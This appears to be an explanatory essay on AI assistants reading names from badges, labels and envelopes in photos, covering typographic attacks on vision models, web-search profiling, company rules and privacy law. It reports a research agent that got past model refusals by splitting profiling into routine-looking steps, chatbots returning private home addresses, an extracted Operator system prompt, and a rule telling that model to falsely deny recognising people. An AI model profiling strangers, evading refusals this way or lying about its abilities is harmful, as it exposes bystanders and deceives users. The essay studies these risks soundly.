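None of these experiments used envelopes, prescription labels or call screens, and a chat assistant describes people in words instead of drawing boxes around them. The results suggest that an assistant will usually match a badge to its wearer when one or two people are clearly visible, but will be less reliable in a group photo of people in the same uniform.

### When writing overrides the picture

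Writing in a picture can also mislead a model about what the picture shows. A *typographic attack* is a deliberate attempt to do this by adding a misleading word to the image. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 real photos containing misleading words, covering hundreds of kinds of object, and found that the words made models significantly less accurate. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) reported that such attacks reduced models' accuracy at classifying images by up to 33%. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that using a larger language model made a system less vulnerable and better at understanding the writing, so a system that reads well isn't necessarily easier to fool.

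These tests used misleading words for objects, which are easier to check than people's names. An apple still looks like an apple whatever word is next to it, but the writing in a photo is normally the only evidence of a stranger's name, so a model that doesn't recognise faces has little to check a badge against.

Sometimes the rest of the picture gives reason to doubt that a badge belongs to the person wearing it. If a six-year-old is wearing a hospital badge that reads "Priya N., RN", the obvious explanation is that she has borrowed her mother's. A model that gave too much weight to the writing would describe the child as a registered nurse. An adult wearing someone else's badge to deceive people would be much harder for an assistant or anyone else to detect.

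### The harm of a wrong name

Suppose someone who lives in a block of flats photographs a man walking off with a parcel and asks an assistant who he is. The only name in the picture is on the parcel's label. If the man is a thief, that name probably belongs to his victim, and an assistant that gives it as the man's name accuses the victim of the theft. The user might then post the name in the building's group chat, where the other residents would see an accusation against their neighbour but not the photo or the faulty reasoning behind it.

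With the prescription bottle, one mistake can harm two people. If the assistant wrongly tells the visitor that the man in the chair is W. Bell and takes the drug on the label, the visitor will associate the man with a medical condition he may not have. If the visitor knows him from work, the claim could reach his colleagues or employer. The visitor also learns what drug the real Bell takes. Neither the man nor Bell is part of the conversation, so neither can correct the mistake.

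A careful transcription of a name can be accurate and still leave the user wrongly believing that the name belongs to the person in the picture. If the user asks "Who is he?" about a man carrying a parcel and the assistant replies only that the name on the label is "D. Osei", many people would take that as the answer. The assistant would have to add that a name on a parcel doesn't show who is carrying it.

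## What a name makes it possible to find out

A search for "Priya N." would return far too many people, so the visitor needs other details from the photo to narrow the results. The logo on her card shows where she works, "RN" is her job, and her scrubs fit that job. His phone has probably also saved the date and place in the image file. To look her up, he would search for these details together and check the results against the photo.

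### From the badge to a search result

Suppose the logo belongs to Quayside Clinic and the visitor searches for "Priya nurse Quayside Clinic". The results include the clinic's staff page, which lists a registered nurse called Priya Nair, and an old profile of a Priya Novak, who worked there as a receptionist until 2019. He can rule out Novak because her job and dates don't fit. He then searches for "Priya Nair" and finds the running club.

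The second match is weaker than the first. The staff page matches the badge on first name, initial, job and employer, but the club's results match only on name and town, so the runner could be someone else. A photo on the club's page might show whether the runner is the nurse, but comparing it with the nurse's face would be facial recognition.

Namesakes can complicate a search. In *I asked ChatGPT to find everything the internet knows about me*, Elton Jones describes giving ChatGPT his name, occupation and employer. He warned it not to assume that people with the same name were the same person, but the search still turned up another Elton Jones.

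Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the facial recognition company Clearview is testing a tool that matches a face, then searches for the person's employer, possible addresses and social media accounts. If the photo shows a legible name badge, a searcher can skip the face match and go straight to the other searches.

Looking up a name can also identify someone who isn't in the photo. Lawyers call the risk that someone could work out who a person is by combining separate pieces of information "jigsaw identification". VWV's *EAT Holds That Tribunals Must Fully Address The Risk Of Jigsaw Identification* (2026) describes a British employment case in which the tribunal had withheld the name of the claimant's disabled child. Someone could still use the claimant's current professional name to find a former one, and use that to identify the child.

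### How many people share a name

Suppose that 1 person in 2,000 has a particular first name and 1 in 5,000 has a particular surname. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two are independent, meaning that a person's first name tells you nothing about their surname or where they work. The expected number of people with a name is the size of the group multiplied by the share of people who have it:

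- First name in a city of one million: 1,000,000 × 1/2,000 = 500
- First name and surname in the same city: 1,000,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/5,000 = 0.1
- First name at an employer with 400 staff: 400 × 1/2,000 = 0.2

The expected count of 0.2 people applies to a name chosen in advance. The visitor has seen the badge, so he knows that at least one Priya works there and needs to know whether there is another. The chance that none of the other 399 employees shares her first name is (1 − 1/2,000)^399, or about 82%. The chance that nobody else in the city shares someone's full name is about 90%, so a first name and a visible employer single a person out almost as well as a full name and a city.

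The initial on Priya's badge narrows the search further. If 1 surname in 20 begins with N, the chance that she is the only Priya N. at the clinic rises to 99%. A first name alone is less identifying at a larger employer. A hospital with 8,000 staff would have about four people named Priya, while a shop with 40 would almost never have two.

The weak point of the calculation is its assumption of independence, because names cluster by age, region and ethnic background. If Priya is ten times as common among the clinic's staff as in the city, the expected number of Priyas on the staff rises from 0.2 to 2. If 1 in 200 of the city's Priyas has the surname Nair, the expected number of Priya Nairs in the city is 2.5 rather than 0.1. Assuming independence tends to make ordinary combinations of names look rarer than they are.

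Even a unique name is useful to a stranger only if something public connects it to the person. If the clinic had no staff page, the visitor could know that it employed only one Priya N. and still not learn her surname.

### When the assistant can search the web

An assistant without web access can only use what its model learned in training, which for most private people is little or nothing. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference a search tool makes. They gave a range of assistants the full names and affiliations of 30 consenting computer scientists, roughly what a stranger could read on a work badge that shows a full name.

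Without search, GPT-4o refused 10% of the requests and gave no correct facts in response to the rest. With search, it refused none, and 71% of its facts were true and about the right person. When it could also reason before answering, it gave about nine facts per person, and 92% were correct. By comparison, only 3% of DeepSeek V3's facts were correct with search, and only 4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were correct with search and reasoning. These two assistants evidently failed to identify which search results were about the right person.

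A model can guess some things about a person from a name alone, even though GPT-4o scored zero without search. PPC Land's *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* reports on a study in which the model, given only a first name and surname, was more than 70% accurate on four features, including eye colour. These guesses were about general traits, though, and would not help anyone find the person.

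Chen and colleagues also built their own search agent, IcebergExplorer. It writes search queries, discards unpromising results, reads the remaining pages and follows their links. It then adds, corrects or deletes facts in a profile, and uses the profile to write the next queries. When it finds a photo, a vision model transcribes any readable text in the background, so a name from one picture can lead the agent to text in another.

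The agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro found about 96 facts per person in 21 minutes for less than $3, and 93% of them were correct. Human experts found about 15 in 18 minutes, all correct. A version running on GPT-4o found 70 facts in about five minutes, though it refused to profile 30% of the people.

Computer scientists leave far more traces online than most people do. In a second study, with 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations, the agent found about 68 facts per person, and the volunteers judged its findings 92% accurate. Through one volunteer's home page, the agent found a public account about hobbies. It used the places and times of the posts to work out the person's weekly commute and the location of the family home, neither of which appeared in any single source. Chen and colleagues note that half of their main participants were scholars and treat the results as a likely upper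 bound. A nurse whose only traces are a staff page and some race times would have a much shorter profile.

They also instructed the models to refuse privacy-related tasks, but the models still carried out nearly every step. GPT-4o refused 7% of the reasoning steps and none of the other steps. The agent had divided the work into routine-looking jobs, such as scoring a search result or updating a list of facts.

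Few visitors would spend 18 minutes researching a nurse out of curiosity, but many might type a single question. The user may not intend a lookup, because an assistant with a search tool could decide to run the searches itself when asked "Who is this?" *Contextual Identity Laundering* reports that Claude ran such searches using clues in photos of public figures.

For some people, a name alone is enough to find a home address. In December 2025, Futurism gave xAI's chatbot Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, each followed by the word "address". Grok returned ten current home addresses and, according to Business Today's *Elon Musk's Grok AI leaks home addresses and personal information* (2025), seven former ones. Sherman's *Dear Chatbots* (2026) connects such answers to data brokers, which compile and sell personal information.

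An out-of-date address can also do harm. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter found that the assistant had an old address and an old phone number for him. Someone who went to that address to confront him would find whoever lives there now.

### What the object discloses besides the name

| Object | Other information on it | What a stranger could learn or do |
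|---|---|---|
| Work badge | Employer and job | Find a staff page or professional register |
| Envelope | Home address | Go to the house |
| Prescription label | Drug and dose | Infer a likely illness |
| Identity card | Date of birth and card number | Tell namesakes apart, or impersonate the holder |
| Screen | Messages and contacts | Read other people's private conversations |

The badge gives a stranger the most help with a search, but the envelope may be more dangerous because it makes a search unnecessary.

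A prescription label also reveals sensitive health information straight away, though how much depends on the drug. Insulin almost always means diabetes, whereas doctors prescribe propranolol for high blood pressure, migraine and anxiety, among other things. Even an uncertain inference is about someone's health, and data protection law protects health information more strictly than most other kinds.

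The date of birth on an identity card is usually enough to tell its holder apart from others with the same name. Suppose 1,000 people in the city share a name and their ages are spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 29,200 possible dates of birth (80 × 365), so the expected number of others who share both a given person's name and date of birth is 999/29,200, or about 0.03. The date also stays the same for life, unlike an employer or an address.

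A photo of a screen can expose people who have never been to the clinic. If the receptionist has a chat open behind the video call, the photo may include a message from her sister about a divorce. The sister didn't choose to share it with people in the waiting room or an assistant.

Visible text can link someone to a workplace even without a name. In LBC's *Abused NHS workers receiving as little as 60p a month in compensation*, a nurse at a Middlesbrough hospital said people had smashed the windows of staff cars. She feared that attackers could pick out staff by the parking permits in their windscreens.

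*Doxxing*, or publishing someone's personal information without their consent, typically involves putting these details together. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 people in China who had experienced it. The attackers usually circulated several details together, such as a phone number with a real name, a workplace or a profile photo. A picture of a nurse wearing a full-name badge already combines the nurse's name, workplace and photo.

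### Why employers removed surnames from badges

Hospitals worried about people looking up staff by name before chat assistants could do it. Pennsylvania used to require health workers to wear badges with their first and last names. Security Magazine's *Proposed bill would remove surnames from medical staff ID badges* reports that a supporter of changing the law argued the rule had helped patients stalk and threaten staff. The state later dropped the surname requirement, and Penn State Health News' *New photo identification badge policy allows last name to be omitted* explains that the hospital group then let its employees leave theirs off. The group's head of human resources said web and social media searches made it too easy to find and harass someone.

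Elsewhere, staff pushed to keep their surnames off their badges. At the University of Iowa's hospital, more than 500 nurses and other workers covered their surnames with stickers. Managers first reminded them of the rules, but The Gazette reports that they revised the policy after continued complaints about stalking on Facebook and patients turning up at employees' homes. Santa Clara County (2024) and its nurses' association jointly asked for permission to let nurses display only a first name. They cited past incidents at the county's facilities and said the change would reduce online stalking and unwanted contact through social media.

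A Canadian dispute tested how much evidence such a change needs. A union challenged the Prairie North health region in Saskatchewan over its introduction of name tags with full names. OHS Insider's *Name Tag Policy Requiring Last Names Suspended Due to Safety Concerns* reports that an arbitration panel suspended the policy because of the risk that surnames made it easier for patients and their families to contact staff outside work, even though nobody had attributed an incident to the new tags. In OHS Canada's *Healthcare facilities updating nametags after safety concerns*, a union representative described a nurse whom a patient's relative had threatened at work and then stalked at home. The employer said it had not known of any specific incidents beforehand. The decision dates from about 2016, when Head Tale's *Saskatchewan Arbitrator Rules Healthcare Workers Don’t Need To Wear Full Name*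 discussed it as recent news.

The available figures on harassment mostly cover mistreatment at work in general. Security Magazine reports that the rate of serious workplace violence is four times as high in health care as in private industry, but this includes all kinds of violence. In Australia, the shopworkers' union SDA surveyed more than 3,400 members with the country's human rights commission. SDA (2019) reported that 39% had experienced sexual harassment at work in the previous five years, and SDA's *Everyone's Business* (2019) attributes 36% of incidents to customers. In Britain, Usdaw (2026), another shopworkers' union, found that nearly 80% of shopworkers had suffered verbal abuse in the past year. The main triggers it lists are staff shortages, shoplifting and checks on age-restricted goods. These surveys show that customers mistreat many workers, but they don't show how often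 a name helped a customer continue the harassment elsewhere.

Some personal information on a badge may even help workers. QUT's *As retail workers brace for the silly season* describes shop workers who wore a second badge with a detail such as "I'm a daughter". One said it made customers see staff as equals. The researchers also tested the idea on 940 customers, some of whom imagined poor service and then saw AI-generated pictures of fictional workers, so those results reflect reactions to a scenario more than behaviour in a shop. "I'm a daughter" makes a worker seem more human without helping anyone find her, so shops could use such badges and still leave off surnames.

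Employers have compromised in different ways. Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, shortened the names on its badges to a first name and last initial. Yale New Haven Health prints the short form on one side and the full name on the other, but keeps full names on both sides for doctors and supervisors. A two-sided badge on a lanyard can easily turn over, though, so a photo may still show the full name.

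Removing the surname from a badge still leaves the first name, job and employer, which together may fit only one person in a small clinic. The change works best if the employer also keeps full names off its website. It hinders patients less than it hinders stalkers, because a patient with a complaint can give the hospital a first name, a ward and a date, and the hospital can check its rota.

### What the rest of the picture gives away

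Vision-language models can also infer personal details from a photo that contains no name. For *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected pictures, mostly of rooms and belongings, that people had posted on Reddit. The researchers labelled what they could work out about each user, such as age, sex, income or home location, and dropped any label that the user's comments contradicted.

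GPT-4V, the strongest of the seven models, got 77.6% of the 554 labels right. It scored 76.4% on images that showed no part of a person. Its accuracy was 94.5% for sex and 87% for home location, but only 46.3% for income. A home location counted as correct if the country was right, even if the label was more specific.

Some of the clues were writing. In one example, GPT-4V requested a close-up of a kitchen document that was too small to read, then identified it as a Colorado tax filing. Other clues were visual, such as a football team's logo on a dormitory wall. Tömekçe and colleagues did not score the two kinds separately, but they did test the effect of zooming. Letting the model enlarge small areas raised its accuracy on precise home locations by about 6.5 percentage points but didn't change how often it got at least the country right. This suggests that larger features were enough to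 identify the country, and that small ones, including emblems as well as writing, helped with the city or state.

Buildings and landscapes can be enough to show where a photo was taken, even without a sign. For Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online*, a writer gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a picture of the Strand in London, and all three recognised it from the vehicles and buildings. They also identified an almost empty road as Russian from little more than the trees and road markings.

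With more pictures, models can attempt broader profiles. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) used 2,510 images from 251 people, about ten each, to infer traits such as age, location, personality and social status. Such a profile exposes people differently from a badge, because a description like "woman in her thirties, probably a nurse, lives in Bristol" fits a great many people, and picking out one of them takes a name or another specific detail. A profile can still help someone who has a name, because it can supply the city needed to search for it.

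Text can also mislead a search. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes Grok's attempt to work out where a photo of flooding in Valencia was taken. Grok picked up the licence plate, the architecture and the flood, but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach". In the clinic, a tote bag from another hospital at the nurse's feet might have the same effect. An assistant that took the bag as a sign of her employer would search the wrong staff page and might find a different Priya.

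## What company rules and the law count as identification

Companies use "identify" to mean either recognising someone from their face or telling a user someone's name, however the assistant found it. An assistant that reads Priya's name from her badge can identify her in the second sense without recognising her face.

Company rules on identifying people in photos come in three kinds. *Method rules* forbid an assistant to recognise people by their faces. *Result rules* forbid it to name people in pictures. *Handling permissions* let it work with material the user has supplied, even if that includes private details. Some companies have more than one kind, and these can conflict over whether the assistant may give the name on a badge.

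### Method rules: recognising a face

Anthropic introduced its "face blind" instruction in July 2024, in the system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A system prompt is the set of instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Willison (2024) reported in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Anthropic used these prompts only in its own apps, so developers who connected to Claude directly got the model without them.

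Anthropic's *System Prompts* includes a longer version for Claude Haiku 3.5, which must date from February 2025 or later because it mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In that version, Claude should describe a picture as if it couldn't recognise anybody in it. It shouldn't hint at facts it could know only by recognising the person, such as their occupation. If the user supplies a name, Claude can discuss the named individual but shouldn't confirm that the picture shows them.

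A face-blind visitor to the clinic could still read Priya's badge, and people with face blindness often rely on such clues. By the same reasoning, Claude could give her name and say that she is a registered nurse, because both details are on the badge. But the instruction forbids naming anyone in a picture with a face, so Claude has to choose between the instruction's purpose and its wording.

The instruction also doesn't apply when the picture contains no face, and Claude should then "respond normally". If the visitor photographs only the prescription bottle, the instruction doesn't restrict what Claude can read out, even though the label is the most sensitive text in the room. It does restrict reading Priya's badge when her face is in the photo, although she wears the badge so that people can read it.

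Anthropic's more recent prompt, dated 1 September 2026 and given in its *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), has no face-blind instruction and no other rule about people in images. Anthropic may still have the policy. The prompt lists an "image_reminder" among the messages that Anthropic may add to a conversation, for instance when an automated filter flags it, but doesn't include the reminder's text. Willison has pointed out that the published prompts also omit the descriptions of the model's tools. A company can also train a model to refuse without any written instruction.

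### Result rules: giving a name

Anthropic tells developers in its current *Vision* guide that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". This limit appears under the heading "People identification", so Anthropic treats naming as identification, and it makes no exception for a name that Claude reads from text in the image.

The guide refers developers to Anthropic's usage policy for the reason behind its rule. The relevant part seems to be the section on privacy and identity. In the version that took effect in September 2025, this section forbids users to collect or misuse private information without permission, and its examples include health data and facial recognition. A first name on a badge is hardly private in that sense, so the guide's rule is broader than that section.

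The rule's scope depends on what it means to name a person in an image. On a narrow reading, Claude breaks the rule only when it states that a visible person has a particular name, so "She is Priya N." breaks it and "The badge reads 'Priya N., RN'" doesn't. On a broad reading, Claude breaks it by giving any name that belongs to someone in the picture. The narrow reading fits the rest of the guide better, because Anthropic directs developers there to advice on extracting the contents of forms, and most forms have someone's name on them.

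Under a different rule in the Fable 5.1 prompt, Claude should not use a name that the user hasn't given, including one it has inferred from an email address or username. Anthropic explains that any name Claude supplies is a claim about who someone is, and Claude cannot verify it. The rule appears in a passage about the limits of Claude's knowledge, and Anthropic was probably thinking of cases like guessing that "mkowalski88" is called Kowalski, but the reasoning also suits photos. Claude can check against the picture that a badge reads "Priya N., RN", but it cannot verify that the woman in the picture is Priya N.

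It is less clear whether the rule covers the clinic photo. The visitor has given Claude the name by uploading a photo that shows it, but he may not have noticed it and has not told Claude whose it is.

AWS has the broadest wording. Its undated page on the limitations of Amazon Nova states that the models don't support identifying or naming individuals "in images, documents or videos". If "documents" has its ordinary meaning, Nova should refuse to say who signed a contract. Businesses use such models to process contracts and invoices, so AWS may have meant photographs inside documents, but it doesn't explain. AWS also presents the limit as a missing capability, then adds that the models will refuse. A model that can read small print can read a signatory's name, so the limit is more a policy than a missing capability.

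OpenAI wrote a stricter rule for Operator, an agent that could use websites on a person's behalf. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes a copy of the prompt that the security researcher Johann Rehberger extracted. OpenAI did not publish the prompt, and it replaced Operator with a newer agent later that year, so the text is evidence of the company's thinking in January 2025, not of its current rules.

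Operator's prompt forbade it to name any real person in an image, however famous, or to mention that the person was well known. If it recognised somebody, it had to claim, falsely, that it didn't know who they were, without explaining the policy. A user might then conclude that the model had failed to read a badge or recognise a face, and try again with a better photo.

Another line instructed the model to ignore names "in image descriptions because you can't tell". This could mean that Operator should leave names out of the descriptions it writes, or it could refer to captions, which an agent would often see on websites. If a news site's caption reads "Jane Smith with colleagues", the agent can't tell which of the four women in the photo is Jane Smith. The second reading fits "because you can't tell" better and matches the concern about attribution in the Fable 5.1 prompt. On the first reading,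 Operator would also have had to leave out Priya's name when describing the waiting room.

### Handling permissions: what the user supplies

The Operator prompt that banned naming people also permitted "OCR transcription of sensitive PII" (personally identifiable information) and gave identity cards and credit cards as examples. This makes sense for an agent that fills in forms, because a user booking a flight may need it to copy their passport number.

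Oddly, the two rules together let a user learn much more from a permitted request than from a forbidden one. Suppose a user uploads a photo of somebody else's driving licence. If he asks who the man in the portrait is, Operator must say it doesn't know, but if he asks it to copy the text on the card, it can give the man's full name, date of birth and address.

OpenAI set out a more general version of the permission in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. In the 27 October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) first tells the assistant to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is online. Whether information is private depends partly on context. For example, the assistant can give a user in Toronto the phone number of the mayor's office but not the mayor's personal mobile number. If a user wants contact details for everyone at Acme,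 a company, the assistant cannot give out their home addresses.

It then makes an exception for content that the user directly provides. The assistant should translate, summarise, classify or reformat such content even if it would normally withhold the information. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. Refusing would break the rules. OpenAI reasons that transforming something the user already has adds little risk, though it is debatable whether that holds for a photo of strangers.

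The exception has limits that matter for the clinic photo:

- The output must come from the user's own material, and the assistant must not infer missing parts of it. Reading "R. Tanner, 8 Quay Street" meets this condition, but completing a half-hidden surname seems not to.
- The assistant can't use a link or title from the user to retrieve restricted content. Finding Priya's surname on a staff page is a lookup, so the ordinary privacy rule would apply to it.
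- The exception overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content. If OpenAI has a separate rule against identifying people in images, as it did for Operator, that rule still applies.

"The man in the chair is W. Bell" is a harder case. The name appears in the photo, but the assistant has inferred that it belongs to the man. OpenAI allows the assistant to "analyze" what the user provides as well as transform it, but doesn't explain whether analysis includes guessing who someone is.

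The privacy rule and the exception both have "root" authority, the highest level in the document, so neither users nor developers can override them. The document is still partly an aim, as OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a framework for model behaviour. OpenAI says in a separate document on privacy that it also trains its models to reject requests for private information that exists online.

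OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates since the October 2025 edition on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026. The notes describe changes concerning teenagers, unsupported premises and how the model describes its own abilities, as well as some unspecified small edits. They don't mention privacy, so the rules on private information and user-supplied content have probably stayed much the same.

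### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large companies' public policies mostly cover what users may do and don't specify what the assistant should answer. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent, and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. The January 2025 version of xAI's acceptable use policy is shorter on this point and prohibits violating a person's privacy.

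Microsoft's rule for developers depends on the method they use. Since June 2022, it has required new customers to apply before they can use facial recognition in its Azure cloud service. A developer would not need that approval to read name badges with Azure's ordinary text recognition.

Meta's policy for Llama 3.2, the first Llama release with models that accept images, comes closest to addressing attribution. The September 2024 text prohibits users from disclosing or inferring private or sensitive information about individuals, including their identity and health, unless they have a legal right to do so. A user who decides that the man in the chair is W. Bell and takes the drug on the label is inferring both his identity and something about his health. Reading the badge aloud is much less likely to break the policy, because Priya's first name and job are not obviously private. As with Google's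 policy, the answer depends on the law.

### Applying the rules to the clinic photo

The table shows how each kind of rule applies to possible answers about the clinic photo. The column for result rules uses the literal meaning of "people in images", and the column for handling permissions is based on the Model Spec.

| Answer | Method rule | Result rule | Handling permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The badge reads 'Priya N., RN'" | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
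| "She is Priya N." | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |
| "The label reads 'W. Bell'", with drug and dose | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |
| "The man in the chair is W. Bell" | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear |
| "The envelope is for R. Tanner, 8 Quay Street" | Allowed | Allowed, unless Tanner is in the picture | Allowed |
| "The nurse's surname is Nair", from the staff page | Allowed | Forbidden | Not covered |

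A pure method rule allows every answer here, since none of them requires recognising a face. That includes the guess about W. Bell, which is the answer most likely to be both wrong and harmful. A result rule stops that guess, but it also stops the assistant from telling a blind patient that the nurse in front of her is Priya N., because it treats a strong inference from a worn badge the same as a weak one from a bottle on a chair.

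The handling permission has the opposite weakness, since it lets the assistant read out Bell's drug and dose to a stranger because they took the photo. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the right to provide what they upload, so under this rule the assistant has no reason to ask whose bottle it is.

None of these rules or laws gives R. Tanner much protection. He may not be in the photo, and if he isn't, a rule about naming people in images doesn't cover him. The Model Spec's Acme example treats home addresses as private, but there the assistant would have had to search for them.

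Anthropic and AWS also mention no exception to the result rules for users themselves. A nurse who photographs her own badge to check that the print is legible is still a person in an image. Under the face-blind prompt, she could tell Claude who she was and then discuss herself by name, but Claude still couldn't confirm that she was the woman in the picture.

### The rule for voices

OpenAI has been clearer about a similar problem with speech. GPT-4o could process audio directly, so it might have recognised people by their voices. In the GPT-4o system card of August 2024, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse requests to identify a speaker from their voice, while still allowing it to use the words the person spoke.

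According to the card, the model should connect the words "four score and seven years ago" with Abraham Lincoln when an ordinary person says them, but should refuse to say who is speaking when a celebrity reads out a random sentence. The model may also name the speaker when the content of the recording explicitly identifies them.

If a voice is like a face and spoken words are like writing, an equivalent rule for photos would forbid the assistant from recognising Priya's face but allow it to use her badge. Such a rule would restrict the method of identification, with a stated exception for text, and would settle the question that Anthropic's guide leaves open.

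The Lincoln case is closer to transcription than to attribution because the model names the source of the words without identifying the person reciting them. Similarly, "The label reads 'W. Bell'" gives the name on the label but doesn't name the man in the chair.

A recording that identifies its speaker is more like a badge. In "Hello, this is Priya from the clinic", the word "this" connects the name to the voice. A badge has no such word, but people customarily wear their own badges, which connects the name to the wearer. The bottle has neither connection, so it is more like a recording in which someone says "Thanks, Priya" and the name is not the speaker's. A photo version of the rule would therefore need to specify what counts as explicit, and a worn badge would be a much better candidate than an object lying nearby.

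### Personal data without biometrics

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, the test is whether information is personal data, regardless of whether an assistant "identified" someone in a company's sense. Information is personal data if the person it relates to is identifiable. Under Article 4, it is enough that others can identify the person indirectly, and the first identifier the article lists is a name. Britain kept the same definition after leaving the EU.

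"Priya N., RN" easily meets the definition if the clinic's logo is visible. Even without her surname, her first name, initial, job and employer probably fit only one person. A recital in the regulation's explanatory introduction says to consider the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, including their cost and the time they take. Searching a staff page takes little time or money. In *Breyer*, a 2016 case about internet addresses, the EU's Court of Justice held that one party need not hold all the information needed to identify someone. It can be enough that another party has the missing piece and there is a lawful way to obtain it.

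A badge that reads only "Priya", with no logo or other clue to the place, might not make her identifiable to a stranger who found the photo online, but it would still identify her to the clinic.

Biometric data is a narrower category. Under Article 4 it is personal data that meets three further conditions:

1. It results from specific technical processing.
2. It relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.
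3. It allows or confirms the person's unique identification.

Priya's name is personal data, but it doesn't become biometric data when a computer reads it from a photo. Text recognition is arguably technical processing, and the name may well single her out, but the second condition fails because the letters on a card are not a characteristic of her body or behaviour. If the clinic printed a different name on the card, the model would read that name regardless of her face.

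The same distinction applies to handwriting. Reading the name "R. Tanner" on a handwritten envelope involves no biometric data, but comparing the shapes and slant of the letters with samples to identify the writer could, because handwriting style is a behavioural characteristic. Under another recital, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them by specific technical means that allow unique identification, such as face-matching software.

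Article 9 of the GDPR gives biometric data extra protection when somebody uses it to identify a person uniquely. The article also protects health data, so an assistant that avoids biometrics can still fall under it. In the *Lindenapotheke* case of October 2024, the Court of Justice held that customers' order details for medicines bought online from a German pharmacy were health data, even though the medicines needed no prescription and the customers were only probably buying them for themselves.

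The label on the bottle, with W. Bell's name, drug and dose, is health data about Bell. In *Lindenapotheke*, the protection for health data applied even though it was uncertain who would take the medicine. A statement that the man in the chair is Bell might therefore also count as health data about that man, even if it is a guess. If the statement is wrong, it also raises a problem under Article 5, which requires personal data to be accurate.

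A company responsible for processing personal data needs a legal basis for it. For Priya's name, an assistant's provider might argue that it has a legitimate interest in answering users' questions and that her interests don't outweigh it. For Bell's label, the provider would also need one of the exceptions in Article 9. Consent is one, but Bell hasn't given it. Another covers data that a person has manifestly made public. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that this requires a clear, deliberate choice to make the data available to everyone, and leaving a bottle on a chair is very unlikely to meet that standard.

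Search engines had a comparable problem, because they index sensitive pages without knowing what is in them. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that the restrictions on sensitive data apply to a search engine within the limits of its responsibilities and powers, which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. A provider could argue for similar treatment when a user uploads a photo that happens to contain a prescription label. The argument is weaker if the user specifically asks what the label says, because the assistant then picks out and repeats the health data.

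### When the household exemption applies

The visitor himself may not have to comply with the GDPR, because Article 2 exempts people who process personal data for purely personal or household activities. Photographing a waiting room and asking what a badge says, for his own information, probably qualifies.

In *Lindqvist*, a 2003 case under the law that preceded the GDPR, the Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer's web pages about her colleagues, because an indefinite number of people could read the pages. She had given some colleagues' full names and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. The court held that naming people on a web page was processing of personal data and that the foot injury was health data. The visitor would be in much the same position if he posted Priya's name or Bell's prescription publicly.

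The court read the exemption narrowly again in *Ryneš* in 2014. A Czech homeowner had installed a camera to protect his house, and it also recorded the street and the entrance to the house opposite. The court held that the recording was not purely personal because it continuously covered public space. A single photo of a waiting room is much less intrusive than constant recording, but smart glasses that read every badge their wearer passes would be closer to the homeowner's camera.

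The exemption also covers only the person doing the personal activity. According to a recital, the regulation still applies to organisations that provide the means for that activity, so the visitor can be exempt while the company running the assistant is not. If the clinic's receptionist uploaded the same photo for work, the exemption would not cover her, and the clinic would normally be responsible.

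### Biometric identification in the EU AI Act

Article 3 of the EU AI Act of 2024 defines *biometric identification* narrowly, as the automated recognition of human features to establish someone's identity by comparing their biometric data with data about individuals in a database. The definition doesn't cover an assistant that reads Priya's name from a card, because the assistant recognises no human features and compares no biometric data with a database.

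The act would apply more readily to an assistant that compared Priya's face with a collection of staff portraits and returned the closest match than to one that read her name from visible text. The user might receive the same name in both cases, but the act distinguishes them by how the system found the name, so on this point it works like a method rule.

The definition covers bodily features whether or not they are matched against a government or police database, but the act's strictest provisions are narrower. Article 5 bans the use of real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people. It also bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Neither ban concerns name badges.

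The act treats *biometric verification*, a one-to-one comparison to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as a separate category. If a user uploaded a photo of a man holding an identity card and asked whether the card was his, comparing his face with the portrait would be biometric verification, but reading the name under the portrait would not.

### Illinois and the face in the same photo

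Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a private company to give written notice and get a written release before it collects someone's biometric identifier. These identifiers include face scans and voiceprints, so the law is also relevant to OpenAI's rule for voices. People can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. A 2024 amendment limits how often one person can recover for repeated collection.

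Facebook's software compared faces in uploaded photos with those of existing users and suggested whom to tag. Illinois users sued, and Facebook settled for $650 million, which a judge approved in 2021. Users could also label a friend by typing the name under a photo, which didn't create a face scan.

The law excludes both photographs and information that a company derives from them. A name that an assistant reads from a photographed badge seems to be a simple example of such information. But the exclusion doesn't protect everything a company extracts from a photo. In *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim over face templates that Google had allegedly made from uploaded pictures, because a template could still be a scan of face geometry.

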